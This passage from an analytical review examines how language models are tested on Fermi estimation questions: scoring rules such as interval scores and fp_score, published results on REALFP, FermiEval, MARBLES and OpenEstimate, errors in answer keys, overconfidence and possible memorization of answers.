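and lower is better. If the range contains the truth, the second term is zero. If it doesn't, each unit of distance costs 20 points at 90 percent confidence and 200 points at 99 percent.

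This formula has the same fault as raw error when applied to ordinary numbers. For a range of 100 to 1,000 and a true value of 2,000, the score at 90 percent confidence is 900 + 20 × 1,000 = 20,900, but it would be 20.9 if the question had asked for the answer in thousands. Qin and Andriushchenko therefore take logarithms of the true value and both ends of the range before applying the formula. In base 10, this range is 1 unit wide and misses the true value by 0.30.

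| Range, when the truth is 2,000 | Score at 90% confidence | Score at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1,000 | 1 + 20 × 0.30 = 7.0 | 1 + 200 × 0.30 = 61.2 |
| 100 to 10,000 | 2 | 2 |

Natural logarithms would make every figure 2.3 times as large, so scores from different tests are comparable only if the tests use the same base. A range that starts at zero is infinitely wide in either base. This is a problem for questions such as how many people a storm will kill, where "0 to 20" is a sensible answer.

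*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) avoids the choice of base by asking models for whole exponents. A model that replies with 2 and 5 gives a range from 10² to 10⁵, and the ordinary interval score is applied directly to the exponents. The smallest possible miss is one full exponent, which adds a penalty of 200 points at 99 percent confidence, twice the penalty for a range a hundred orders of magnitude wide.

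Range scores need a baseline as much as point scores do. Epstein and colleagues report that the vast majority of answers in their source collection lie between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁴⁰. A program that gave that range for every question would score 60 points on each, plus a penalty for the few answers outside it. At 90 percent confidence, this is much worse than the three small commercial models in the study, which averaged between 28 and 31. At 99 percent, the same models averaged between 238 and 322. The program would beat all three unless its misses averaged nearly 0.9 orders of magnitude over all the questions, which would require a fair number of answers to lie very far outside the range.

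### Proper scoring

A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The interval score is proper. If a forecaster raises the lower end of a 90 percent range by a small step, the penalty for width always falls by the size of that step. If the truth is below the range, the penalty for missing also rises by 20 times as much. The two effects balance on average when the chance that the truth lies below the range is 1 in 20. The same holds at the top, so the best range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the forecaster's beliefs, which is an honest 90 percent range. At 99 percent confidence, the multiplier of 200 puts the ends at the 0.5th and 99.5th percentiles. Epstein and colleagues prove the result for the logarithmic version. The same argument works there because taking logarithms preserves the order of the numbers and therefore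 their percentiles.

A similar argument applies to single guesses. Under plain log error with no cap, moving the guess up a little helps if the truth is higher and hurts equally if the truth is lower, so the best guess is the median of the forecaster's beliefs. fp_score agrees as long as the forecaster considers only answers within three orders of magnitude of each other. Beyond that, the floor at zero interferes. Imagine a forecaster who finds a question ambiguous and believes the following:

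- a 40 percent chance that the answer is 100
- a 30 percent chance that it is a million
- a 30 percent chance that it is a billion

Guessing the median, a million, has an expected fp_score of 0.30, because that guess earns full marks if it is right and nothing otherwise. Guessing 100 has a higher expected score, 0.40, but is worse by log error, with an expected miss of 3.3 orders of magnitude against 2.5 for the median. Because of the floor, all distant misses get the same score, so a guesser can score higher by picking the region where the answer is most likely to be and ignoring the rest.

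REALFP's constant baseline seems to show the same effect. By Sentinel's counts, the median answer is between a thousand and a million, and probably a little above 10,000 if the answers in that band are evenly spread. Yet the best constant for fp_score was 1,000. The flaw is milder with a cap at 5 orders of magnitude, and worse when answers are marked right or wrong by whether they fall within half an order of magnitude.

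Scoring by normalized error encourages lower guesses. A forecaster who thinks 100, 1,000 and 10,000 are equally likely should answer 1,000 to minimize expected log error, but 100 to minimize expected normalized error. The expected normalized error is 0.63 for a guess of 100 and 3.3 for a guess of 1,000.

None of this affects a model that has never encountered the scoring rule and simply gives its best estimate. It matters when developers train on the score or adjust their prompts to raise it. Qin and Andriushchenko suggest the logarithmic interval score as a training reward, partly because it is proper. If fp_score were the reward, a model unsure between distant possibilities could learn to shade its answers as the forecaster above would.

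The scores so far use one number or two. A model can also state a whole probability distribution, and the usual proper score for that is the *continuous ranked probability score*. For every possible value x, the forecast implies a probability F(x) that the truth is x or less. With hindsight, that probability should have been 0 for every x below the truth and 1 from the truth upwards. The score is the total squared gap between the two curves:

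CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ truth])² dx

Here 1[x ≥ truth] is 1 when x is at least the truth and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. For Fermi problems, x would range over logarithms. If a forecast puts all its probability on a single number, the score is the absolute log error, so a tester can compare models that give distributions with models that give point estimates.

Sentinel's *Questions* (2026) uses a closely related score, Cramér-log, because its answer keys are distributions. The Grand Canyon response scored 1.507, which matches the total squared gap between the model's curve and the key's, in natural logarithms. The two curves are 1.78 apart, and the formula subtracts 0.22 for the spread of the model's forecast and 0.05 for the spread of the key. If the model had given only its middle value, it would have scored 1.73.

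## Results on published Fermi questions

Most published results on Fermi problems come from two public collections: REALFP, a set of real-world questions that Kalyan and colleagues released in 2021, and a GitHub repository of Science Olympiad questions. Both include the answers, so any model trained after their release may have seen those answers.

### REALFP and SYNTHFP

REALFP's 928 questions come from websites including a Reddit forum devoted to estimation. Kalyan and colleagues reserved about 60 percent of the questions for testing. Expert annotators then added the facts a solver would need and a short program that calculates the answer from them. For the question of how much water a school uses in a week, the facts are that a week has 7 days, a student uses 18 litres a day and the school has 516 students. The program multiplies these to get 65,016 litres. Programs typically have two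 sub-questions, but 176 questions need a longer chain of up to ten. The annotators relied on the internet and their own experience for the facts, which Kalyan and colleagues warn are not always accurate.

SYNTHFP is a larger practice set of 10,000 questions that a program generated from 12 templates and about 500 objects. One template is "How many $x fit in $y?", which yields questions such as how many Olympic pools fit in the Lincoln Memorial Reflecting Pool. The sizes come from the website The Measure of Things. In roughly half of the questions, the worked solution gives a size indirectly, in terms of another object. For example, it may give the area of Indianapolis as a multiple of the area of Nauru, an island country.

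In 2021 Kalyan and colleagues trained T5 on these questions to either state a number directly or write a program, which a computer then ran. The table gives the average fp_scores with different facts in the prompt. The REALFP scores come from a T5 trained on both collections, and the SYNTHFP scores come from one trained only on synthetic questions.

| Facts supplied | REALFP, direct | REALFP, program | SYNTHFP, direct | SYNTHFP, program |
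|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those needed | 0.16 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20, including those needed | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| None | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.84 | 0.18 |

On the real questions, T5 had some success when given the facts and a computer handled the arithmetic, but almost none without the facts. The small neural network that outscored it, at 0.32, had learned mostly from synthetic questions. It scored 0.29 on REALFP after training on SYNTHFP alone, and 0.13 after training on real questions alone.

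In the last row for SYNTHFP, T5's direct answers scored 0.84 without any facts, while its programs scored only 0.18, even though every program ran. If T5 had reached its direct answers by combining the sizes of two objects, it should have been able to write those sizes down. It may instead have learned the answers, or something close to them. Its 8,000 training questions used the same templates and objects as the test, so if each question involves two objects, the average object appeared in about 30 of them. That is enough for T5 to learn which pairs of objects give large ratios.

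This is an inference from the scores, not a finding of the paper, and there is a less suspicious explanation. A T5 trained to imitate the worked solutions would often have attempted a detour like the one through Nauru, and would then have had to guess an object that the question never mentions and its numbers.

### Scores since 2021

Newer models did no better at first. In the 2023 workshop paper *Navigating the Fermi Multiverse*, Rahgouy, Babaei Giglou and colleagues asked two OpenAI models for direct answers to REALFP's test questions. GPT-4 scored 0.22, the same as answering 1,000 every time, and the older GPT-3.5 scored 0.29. When the prompt included the necessary facts, the scores rose to 0.66 for GPT-4 and 0.72 for GPT-3.5.

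One of their examples shows how wrong estimates can still produce a good score. The question is how many jelly beans fill a bucket, and the answer key divides a 19-litre bucket by a 3.4-millilitre bean to get 5,583. In 2021, T5 chose the right division but gave the bucket a volume of 0.005 cubic feet, less than a teacup, and answered 10. GPT-3.5 divided 5 litres by 1 millilitre and answered 5,000, which scores 0.98. Its volumes for the bucket and the bean were both three to four times smaller than the key's, so the errors largely cancelled.

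In *Answering Questions by Meta-Reasoning over Multiple Chains of Thought*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) had another OpenAI model, code-davinci-002, break each question into steps and search Wikipedia at every step. It scored about 0.40 on the test questions, however they combined its attempts. On REALFP's other questions, a single attempt averaged 0.38, and the best of five attempts averaged 0.65. The model therefore often produced a much better estimate than its final one, although choosing the closest of five guesses once the answer is known would raise any guesser's score.

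In *LLM evaluation on Fermi estimation tasks*, the GitHub user sonofhypnos thought the scores of Rahgouy and colleagues were implausibly low and blamed the dataset's unusual programming notation. GPT-4 Turbo scored about 0.57 on 100 questions using ordinary Python instead. The diagnosis is only partly right, because GPT-4 scored 0.22 when it answered directly, without the notation. The improvement probably came from letting the model work through the problem and having a computer do the arithmetic.

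In *LLM for Complex Reasoning Task*, Liu, Rabat Villarreal and colleagues (2025) had each model write its own prompt for every question, at three levels of detail. GPT-4 Turbo scored between 0.47 and 0.50, and Meta's Llama 3 between 0.44 and 0.47. In May 2026, Sentinel gave the questions to a more recent model, which it calls a frontier model but does not name, and asked it to show its reasoning.

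| Run | Model | Method | Average fp_score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalyan and colleagues | T5 | direct answer | 0.21 |
| Rahgouy and colleagues | GPT-4 | direct answer | 0.22 |
| Rahgouy and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | direct answer | 0.29 |
| Yoran and colleagues | code-davinci-002 | steps with Wikipedia search | 0.40 |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | prompts written by the model | 0.40 to 0.42 |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | prompts written by the model | 0.47 to 0.50 |
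| sonofhypnos | GPT-4 Turbo | Python, 100 questions | 0.57 |
| Sentinel | unnamed, 2026 | written reasoning | 0.61 |

Scores rise over time, but the prompting also improves. GPT-3.5 gained more than 0.1 from one study to another, and GPT-4 gained at least twice that, although the model versions may have differed. The scores in the last two rows are too close to rank. Individual scores in the study by Liu and colleagues have a standard deviation of about 0.39, so an average over 100 questions has a standard error of about 0.04.

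### Clear and unclear questions

Liu and colleagues also tested whether models do better on some kinds of question. After dropping two questions with wrong answer keys, they had GPT-3.5 label each remaining question "standard" if it was clear, neutral and concise, and "specific" otherwise. It labeled 252 questions standard, such as what fraction of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, and 304 specific, such as how many golf balls dropped into the world's oceans would submerge all the land. Every model scored higher on the standard questions, by 0.04 to 0.15.

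The published figures for two of the three models, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3, can't all be right. GPT-4 Turbo's overall score with the simplest prompt is 0.466, but its scores on the two groups are 0.511 and 0.467, and an average can't be lower than both of its parts. Both models' "specific" scores match their overall scores to within 0.002 at every level of prompting, so the overall scores seem to have been entered in the "specific" column by mistake. If so, the real gap between the two groups is nearly twice the published one for these models, and for GPT-4 Turbo it would be 0.08 to 0.12 instead of 0.04 to 0.07. GPT-3.5's figures are consistent.

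Liu and colleagues suggest that the concepts in specific questions are unclear or inconsistent in the training data. If so, the models do better on standard questions because training gave them better inputs to recall. But a clear question also leaves less room for a solver to interpret it differently from whoever wrote the answer key, and a short, well-posed question may appear on more web pages, along with its answer. Comparing the two groups of questions doesn't show which explanation is right. The split also depends on how one old model classified the questions, and Liu and colleagues chose that model partly because it divided them more evenly than others did.

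### The 2026 rerun

The median score in Sentinel's rerun was 0.737, well above the mean of 0.606, because a minority of very bad scores pulled the mean down. A score of 0.737 corresponds to an error of about a factor of six, so half of the answers were at least that far from the answer key.

Questions with longer solutions were barely harder. The average score was 0.608 when the reference solution had at most two steps, 0.599 with three or four, and 0.602 with five or more. If every step added an independent error of the same size, going from two inputs to five would increase the typical error by a factor of √(5/2), or about 1.6, and the score would fall to around 0.4. The longest group has only 49 questions, but a drop that large would still have been visible.

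A model that recalled answers would show this flat pattern, since recall doesn't depend on the number of steps. A model that reasoned well but took different steps from the reference solution would show it too. Some steps in the reference solution also add no error, such as the 7 days in a week in the question about the school's water use. Much of the error on short questions may also come from ambiguity, which extra steps wouldn't necessarily increase.

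The size of the answer made more difference. The average score was 0.67 for answers between 1 and 1,000, 0.66 up to a million, 0.62 up to a billion and 0.53 above that. It was only 0.39 for answers below 1, but that figure may be misleading. Sentinel's groups cover all 557 test questions, so they include the 28 without a positive, finite answer that Fortuna and Bertalanič left out. A key of zero or less would count as below 1, and any estimate would score zero against it. If all 28 were among the 53 questions in this group, the other 25 would have averaged 0.83, the highest of any group. Units could also have lowered scores here, since answering 5 for "5 percent" when the key has 0.05 loses two thirds of the score.

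The 15 models that Fortuna and Bertalanič tested were weaker. All had published weights, and they ranged from 3 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They came within half an order of magnitude of the answer on 12 to 34 percent of REALFP questions, compared with about 9 percent for a fixed guess, and on 15 to 46 percent of 500 Science Olympiad questions. gpt-oss-20b did best on REALFP, ahead of two models more than three times its size.

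The researchers switched off any extended reasoning in these models and required the final number before the explanation, so the explanation could not improve the number. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well such models estimate when they can work a problem out first. Even so, gpt-oss-20b's median error was a factor of nine, not much worse than the factor of six for Sentinel's model, which did show its reasoning.

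### Wrong answer keys

Part of the remaining error comes from the answer keys. One REALFP question asks for the population density if everyone who ever lived came back to life. The key assumes that 55 million people have died every year for 120,000 years, although fewer than 55 million people were alive for most of that time. Its answer is about 13,000 people per square kilometre of the Earth's surface, including oceans. A model that assumed 100 billion people have ever lived, which is close to the usual demographic estimates, would answer about 200 and score 0.39.

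Another question is how many lives a year universal mask-wearing would save. The answer key adds the 7 million deaths from air pollution to 41,000 from second-hand smoke, as if masks prevented all of them, and leaves out infectious disease.

The Science Olympiad keys have errors too. The first sample question in the FermiEval paper is how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, and the key gives 10¹³. The state covers about 119,000 square kilometres and a penny is 19 millimetres across, so the answer is about 3 × 10¹⁴ pennies in a square grid. Another example comes from the software company TextQL (2025), which tested three models on 158 questions from the same repository. The key gives 10¹⁰ metres as the distance the world's commercial aircraft fly in a day. With roughly 100,000 flights a day, the average flight would be only 100 kilometres long.

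Estimates of how common such errors are depend on how people looked for them. Yoran and colleagues checked by hand 100 of their system's REALFP answers that had been counted as errors, and found that 6 were valid or had ambiguous questions. In a sample of ten questions, sonofhypnos went through GPT-4's low scores and found two keys that used the wrong variables, one question that didn't specify a unit, and two cases where GPT-4's estimate was better than the key's. In one of those two cases, a question about the Sun's energy, GPT-4 used geometry, while the key relied on wrong figures.

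Fortuna and Bertalanič searched more systematically. They flagged 29 of the 529 questions (5.5 percent) because their models roughly agreed with each other but differed from the key by at least 1.5 orders of magnitude. Only four of the 29 had a value that could be checked independently, and the models were right on all four. Most of the others were badly posed. The method misses smaller errors and any mistake that the models share with the key.

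sonofhypnos concluded that GPT-4 had already reached the limit of what this dataset can measure. The audit suggests otherwise. A perfect solver would score nothing on the 28 questions with no usable answer and at most 0.5 on each of the 29 flagged ones, which leaves an average of about 0.9. Unless smaller errors and ambiguities are very common, models that score around 0.6 still have real mistakes to fix.

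### FermiEval

Epstein and colleagues used the Olympiad repository to test whether models know how uncertain they are. Their benchmark, FermiEval, has 500 questions for testing and another 500 for adjusting the method. A model had to give a range of whole exponents in a reply of fewer than 256 tokens (word fragments), so it had little room to reason. The main models were small commercial ones, now several generations old: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a version of Grok. The Grok model is Grok-3-mini in the text but Grok 4 Fast in the table of scores, so it isn't clear which produced the results.

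On average, 99 percent confidence ranges contained the answer about 65 percent of the time. Asking for higher confidence hardly improved that rate. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the answer 63 percent of the time when the researchers asked for 90 percent confidence, 59 percent when they asked for 95, and 64 percent when they asked for 99.

The interval scores show the same thing. Averaged over the three models, they are 29, 60 and 293 at the three confidence levels, rising almost exactly in proportion to the penalty for a miss (20, 40 and 200 points per unit). This would happen if the models gave much the same ranges whatever the requested confidence, and penalties for misses made up most of the score.

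#### Widening the ranges

To correct this, Epstein and colleagues used *conformal prediction*, a method that widens ranges according to past misses. Let L and U be the ends of a model's range and y the true exponent. For each of the questions set aside for adjustment, calculate

s = max(L − y, y − U)

which is the distance by which the range misses the truth, or a negative number if the truth lies inside it. A range from 3 to 5 gives s = 3 if the true exponent is 8, and s = −1 if it is 4. Sort the n values of s from smallest to largest and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Call it q. Every new range then runs from L − q to U + q.

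With 500 questions and a target of 99 percent, q is the 496th value, or the fifth-largest miss. If the new questions resemble the old ones, the widened ranges will contain the truth at least 99 percent of the time on average. In the test all three models came close to their targets. The average interval score fell by 25 percent at the 90 percent level, 28 percent at 95 and 59 percent at 99. (The abstract gives the reduction as 54 percent.)

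The correction fixes the average but doesn't help the model tell easy questions from hard ones. It adds the same number of powers of ten for a question about soup cans as for one about atoms. At the 99 percent level, a few extreme misses determine that number.

GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities contained information about its uncertainty that its stated ranges did not show. Epstein and colleagues asked the model for a single exponent and looked at the probabilities it assigned to different first tokens. Ranges built from those probabilities had coverage of 85, 89 and 90 percent at the 90, 95 and 99 percent levels. Their interval scores were better than those of the stated ranges at the 95 and 99 percent levels, but worse at 90.

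#### The truncated-belief hypothesis

Epstein and colleagues propose that a model has a reasonable probability distribution for the answer, but that each reply draws on only a randomly positioned slice of it, containing a share β of the total probability. Asked for a 99 percent range, the model gives one that covers 99 percent of the slice, and so only 0.99 × β of the full distribution. With β = 0.65, coverage should be about 59, 62 and 64 percent at the three levels, which is not far from GPT-4o-mini's 63, 59 and 64.

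The hypothesis implies a remedy. Ask the question many times, collect the lower ends of the ranges, and take their α/2 quantile (the value that a share α/2 of them fall below). Each lower end sits at position I + αβ/2 in the full distribution, where I is the start of the slice and is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 − β. The α/2 quantile of these positions is

αβ/2 + (α/2)(1 − β) = α/2

which is where the lower end of an honest range belongs. The same works for the upper ends, and nobody needs to know β.

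Epstein and colleagues prove this result but report no experiment testing it. They also left a related method out of their experiments because it required too many repeated answers. The remedy assumes that the model's full beliefs are accurate, which the coverage figures can't establish. Those figures fit about as well with the simpler explanation that the models pick a range that looks reasonable and pay little attention to the percentage in the prompt.

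### How much recall could explain

Models have had years to learn these answers, and the licence on the download page for REALFP (Kalyan, Kumar and colleagues, 2021, *The Fermi Challenge*) lets anyone copy them. Older web discussions of the same questions may give answers that differ from the key. An increase from 0.21 to 0.61 over five years could therefore reflect better estimation, better prompting, memorized answers or any mixture of these. None of the studies in the table reports a test for contamination, and neither do Fortuna and Bertalanič or Epstein and colleagues. Fortuna and Bertalanič list shared knowledge from similar text as one possible reason their models make the same errors, but don't test it.

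Low scores limit how often a model could have recalled the answer key. A model that had memorized a key and repeated it would score 1 on that question, even if the key was wrong. Half of the answers in Sentinel's rerun were off by a factor of six or more, so the model was not repeating the key on at least half of the questions. The best of the 15 smaller models was not repeating it on about two thirds of them. The small models in FermiEval gave ranges that were supposed to be almost certain to contain the answer, but about a third of the public answers fell outside them. These limits don't rule out recall on the questions that the models got right, which are the ones where it would matter.

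The experiment by Rahgouy and colleagues provides another indirect check for memorization. Including the facts in the prompt raised GPT-4's score from 0.22 to 0.66. The facts should make little difference to a model that has memorized the answers, so the increase suggests that GPT-4 had not memorized many of the answers, or at least could not produce them on request. The same comparison would be harder to interpret with a current model, because a small gap could mean either that the model had memorized the answers or just that it could recall the facts without help.

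REALFP's flaws would allow a more direct test of memorization. Someone estimating a school's water use has no reason to assume exactly 516 students, so a model that uses that number has probably seen the worked solution. Wrong answer keys are even more useful, because a model that memorized them should reproduce errors that a good estimator would be expected to miss. The 29 questions that Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged can't be used to test the same models this way, since they were selected because those models' answers differed from the key. A fair test would start with errors that people found without looking at any model's answers, then count how often a model repeats the key's wrong number.

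## Results on quantities measured or computed for the test

Testers can measure or compute a new quantity so that models can't recall the answer from memory. Researchers have counted objects in containers, computed averages for obscure groups of people and companies, and combined official figures in unusual ways. All three methods make it unlikely that the exact answer was in the training data, but they differ in how well a model can do without working anything out.

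### Counting marbles

Chuang and colleagues filled five containers with each of three kinds of object, which gave 15 questions for their MARBLES test. They counted the objects in each combination three times and took the median as the true answer.

| | Marbles | M&M's | US quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-cup measuring cup | 62 | 210 | 160 |
| Shot glass | 13 | 51 | 42 |
| Starbucks "tall" iced cup | 109 | 382 | 280 |
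| Altoids tin | 22 | 95 | 70 |
| Playing card box | 24 | 96 | 70 |

The researchers also put the questions to 230 students at a US university. They kept only the guesses of students who rated themselves at least "quite familiar" with both the object and the container in a question, which left about 65 guesses per question. The median guess had an average normalized error of 0.57. The models' single answers were much worse, with errors of 1.04 or more, but comparing one answer with the median of about 65 is unfair to the models. When the researchers took the median of 30 answers from each model, three models did about as well as the students or slightly better, with errors of 0.49 to 0.55.

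These errors are not much lower than those of a program that gives every question the same answer. Always answering 24 would give an average error of 0.65. Finding 24 requires the answer key, but always answering 50 would give 0.72. On the more lenient fp_score, always answering 70 would score 0.89.

The 15 questions are also not fully independent. Multiplying the number of marbles by 3.8 gives the number of M&M's to within 13 percent for every container, and multiplying by 2.9 does the same for quarters. The set therefore tests about seven facts, namely the sizes of five containers and two ratios between objects. Seven facts are too few to rank models, and GPT-4's median answers had an error of 1.00, nearly twice that of Llama 2 13B, a much weaker model.

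One example response in the paper shows that a large error in an input need not ruin the score. Asked how many M&M's fill the Starbucks cup, a model divided 355 millilitres by 2.94 millilitres per M&M and answered 122. The true count was 382, so each M&M takes up only 0.93 millilitres, including the air around it. The model's estimate of an M&M's volume was more than three times too large, although leaving out the air offset part of that error. The answer was still just within half an order of magnitude of the true count.

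The training data of the ten models ended between September 2021 and about April 2024, so these results are weak evidence about current models. Newer models may also have seen the answers, because the paper prints all 15. But anyone with a different container can make a new test in about an hour.

### How OpenEstimate generates questions

Counting by hand doesn't scale, and the answers tend to be similar in size. OpenEstimate instead computes its answers from three existing datasets. Glassdoor's contains job listings, PitchBook's covers private companies and their funding, and NHANES is a US government survey that combines interviews with physical examinations. A program creates each question about a subgroup as follows:

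1. Take a quantity, such as body weight, and pick up to three conditions at random, such as having diabetes or taking medication for depression.
2. Keep only the rows of the dataset that meet all the conditions.
3. Reject the combination if too few rows are left.
4. Calculate the average for those rows and its standard error, which is the typical error that comes from having a limited number of rows.
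5. Calculate the average for the whole dataset. Reject the combination if the two averages differ by less than a threshold or by less than the standard error.

The program repeats these steps until it has enough questions, and never uses the same combination twice.

| Dataset | Whole dataset | One condition | Two conditions | Three conditions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glassdoor | 1 | 16 | 20 | 6 | 43 |
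| PitchBook | 4 | 17 | 20 | 20 | 61 |
| NHANES | 14 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 74 |

Renda and colleagues set the threshold at 5 percent, but the rule in their text differs from the one in their published algorithm. In the text, each additional condition has to change the average by at least 5 percent. The algorithm only compares the final subgroup with the whole dataset. Under either rule, the average for a subgroup with three conditions can differ from the overall average by only about 5 percent. Under the text's rule, the difference could be even smaller if one condition raises the average and the next lowers it.

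Models answer with a probability distribution. For a quantity such as a salary, they give the mean and standard deviation of a bell curve. For a share, such as the proportion of people with a disease, they give the two parameters of a beta distribution, which covers only values between 0 and 1. The prompt tells the model to describe its uncertainty about the average, not how much individuals vary, and to compare at least three possible distributions before choosing one.

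### Five real cases

Renda and colleagues compare the models' estimates with the average of a small sample of real cases from the subgroup, for example five patients. The table shows how often the estimate from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025, was closer to the true average than the sample average was.

| Dataset | 5 cases | 10 cases | 20 cases | 30 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
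| Glassdoor | 39% | 26% | 17% | 9% |
| PitchBook | 60% | 50% | 48% | 38% |
| NHANES | 70% | 55% | 45% | 36% |

(The unrounded percentages fit 46, 60 and 73 questions, slightly different from the 43, 61 and 74 that the paper lists.)

The other models were GPT-4, o3-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-235B. Most models' average errors were at least as large as those of five-case samples, and some were much larger. The researchers dropped a sixth model, Llama 3.1 8B, because it made such large mistakes with units. The main result in the conference abstract by Renda and colleagues is that a model's estimate is about as accurate as one based on five samples.

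The models were also overconfident. If their bell curves had been well calibrated, 80 percent of the true values would have fallen within 1.3 standard deviations of the mean. Even for the best models, the range had to extend to about two standard deviations to cover 80 percent of the values on Glassdoor and NHANES, and about three on PitchBook. Asking for percentiles instead of a mean and standard deviation improved the calibration of a model without extended reasoning, mostly by making it less certain, but did not make its estimates noticeably more accurate.

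The samples have an advantage over the models because they come from the same file as the answer. For a question about data scientists' salaries in Virginia, the answer is the average of the Virginia listings in one Glassdoor file. If those listings are old or unusual, a model that estimates real salaries accurately scores worse, while five listings from the file are old or unusual in the same way. This may partly explain why o4-mini did worst on Glassdoor.

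NHANES has a related problem because it deliberately includes extra people from some groups. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) explain in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* that surveys of individuals come with weights for how many Americans each participant represents. OpenEstimate's published algorithm takes an unweighted average, which can differ from the true average for US adults. For some subgroups the difference could reach 5 percent, the threshold for rejecting a question.

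### The recalled average

A question about a subgroup has a simple decomposition:

subgroup average = overall average × effect of condition 1 × effect of condition 2 × effect of condition 3

If the conditions change the result by 5 percent in total, which is only 0.02 orders of magnitude, a model that ignored them and recalled the overall average would get an fp_score of 0.99.

A recalled average could also do well on OpenEstimate's own comparison, because averages of a few cases are noisy. Suppose adults weigh 80 kilograms on average, with a standard deviation of 20 kilograms, and a subgroup averages 84. The average weight of five people from that subgroup has a standard error of 20 ÷ √5, or about 9 kilograms, while a guess of 80 is off by only 4. If weights follow a bell curve, the guess is closer to the subgroup's true average than the five-person average is 65 percent of the time. For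 samples of 10, 20 and 30 people, it is closer 53, 37 and 27 percent of the time. The corresponding figures for o4-mini on NHANES, for samples of 5, 10, 20 and 30, are 70, 55, 45 and 36 percent.

This similarity does not prove that o4-mini ignored the conditions. The 5 percent threshold is a minimum, and many subgroups are presumably further from the overall average. If the subgroup averaged 92 kilograms, the rule would beat the five-person sample only 18 percent of the time, and a model that won 70 percent of the time would clearly have used the conditions. But 14 of the 74 NHANES questions have no conditions, and the rule would give exactly the right answer to those.

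Renda and colleagues report no such baseline. All their baselines are small samples, and they don't say how far a typical subgroup is from the overall average. Their results therefore can't show whether any model did better than recalling one familiar number per quantity. Combining o4-mini's estimate with five cases from the real data gave a result closer to the truth than the five cases alone on 72 to 77 percent of questions, but a recalled average would help in the same way.

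The missing baseline would be easy to calculate, because the program already computes the overall average to apply the threshold, and Renda and colleagues have released their code and data. If a recalled overall average beats five cases on most questions and the models on average do not, the models either recall the overall average incorrectly or adjust it badly.

A fairer version would use the model's own recalled average as the baseline. The tester would ask the model for the average weight of all adults, then for the average in the subgroup, and check whether the second answer is closer than the first to the subgroup's true average. The direction of the adjustment is also informative, because a model that ignored the conditions defining the subgroup would adjust in the right direction only by chance.

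*When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) used a similar control in a different task. It used a Google model's judgments about how eight features of a home affect its price to help predict 1,434 New York City home sales from May and June 2026, which the model could not have memorized. With only 20 sales to learn from, predictions that used the model's judgments had 5.8 percent less error than a standard statistical method and 5.7 percent less than predictions based on anonymized descriptions, so the meaning of the features made a difference. The paper notes that the model may still have recalled stable relationships from older sales. Similarly, knowing that people with diabetes tend to be heavier would help with many OpenEstimate questions, but a model has to apply that knowledge to get any credit beyond what the recalled average would earn.

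Another remedy is to ask for counts instead of averages. Suppose one adult in eight has diabetes, and one in six of those takes medication for depression. If a model is asked how many adults have diabetes and take medication for depression, but ignores the medication, its answer will be six times too high. Counts also test whether the model accounts for correlations between criteria. For instance, diabetes is more common among older people, so multiplying the share of adults with diabetes by the share over 60 underestimates the share who are over 60 and have diabetes.

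### Newer models

Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, ran a similar test on eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all from late 2025. They generated 100 questions from each of four sources: NHANES, Glassdoor, a personality survey and NCD-RisC (a collection of health statistics by country). Each model had to give a number and a 95 percent range.

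At the highest reasoning setting, the median error was 21 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, 23 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 37 percent for GPT-5.2. An overestimate of 23 percent is only 0.09 orders of magnitude, so the best models did very well by the usual standards of Fermi estimation. The models were much worse at judging their uncertainty. Their 95 percent ranges contained the true value only 9 to 44 percent of the time, depending on the model and setting.

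Hobor and colleagues corrected the ranges with a version of conformal prediction, and write that the ranges had to become two to five times as wide. Their formula implies four to ten times as wide, because it extends each new range by two to five times the old range's full width on each side of the estimate.

Some of the errors look more like formatting problems than missing knowledge. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a median error of about 90 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 80 percent, while GPT-4.1, an older model without extended reasoning, had 39 percent. Answering 0.12 when the true figure is 12 percent counts as a 99 percent error, and a model that often did this would have a median error like Haiku's. Hobor and colleagues do not examine this possibility.

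Hobor and colleagues use a weak baseline for questions about percentages: they check whether the model is closer to the truth than an answer of 50 percent. The models beat this baseline 89 percent of the time on the personality questions, which ask for things like the share of Germans who are "extremely high" in conscientiousness. Anyone can tell that such shares are probably small, and a program that always answered 10 percent would beat the baseline whenever the true value was below 30 percent. On NHANES, which mixes common conditions with rare ones, the models beat the baseline only 61 percent of the time. Their median answer there was 18 percent, while the median true value was 40 percent. Hobor and colleagues conclude that models give low figures when they are unsure about health statistics, instead of reasoning from population data.

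More reasoning did not reliably improve accuracy either. GPT-5.2's median error fell from 71 to 37 percent between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, but Claude Opus 4.5's hardly changed, and the researchers found no overall trend across models. Renda and colleagues also found that the reasoning setting had little effect on accuracy. One interpretation is that the models had already learned a typical figure, and further reasoning did not change it. Another is that longer reasoning can't supply missing information, such as how mercury levels relate to body weight.

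### Whether the data gives the answers away

Hobor and colleagues say their statistics do not appear verbatim in published sources, but this is doubtful for a quarter of the questions. The NCD-RisC questions ask for a measure such as diabetes prevalence by country, sex and year, and NCD-RisC publishes its estimates in that form. One of the paper's NHANES examples, the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives, is a standard public health figure. The subgroups in OpenEstimate are more obscure, and those defined by three conditions are unlikely to have been published.

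Some of the underlying data may have been in models' training data. NHANES is free to download, and OpenEstimate's Glassdoor file comes from Kaggle, where users also post analyses of such files. Some of those analyses could include average salaries by state. PitchBook is a subscription service, so its records are less likely to have been in training data in bulk.

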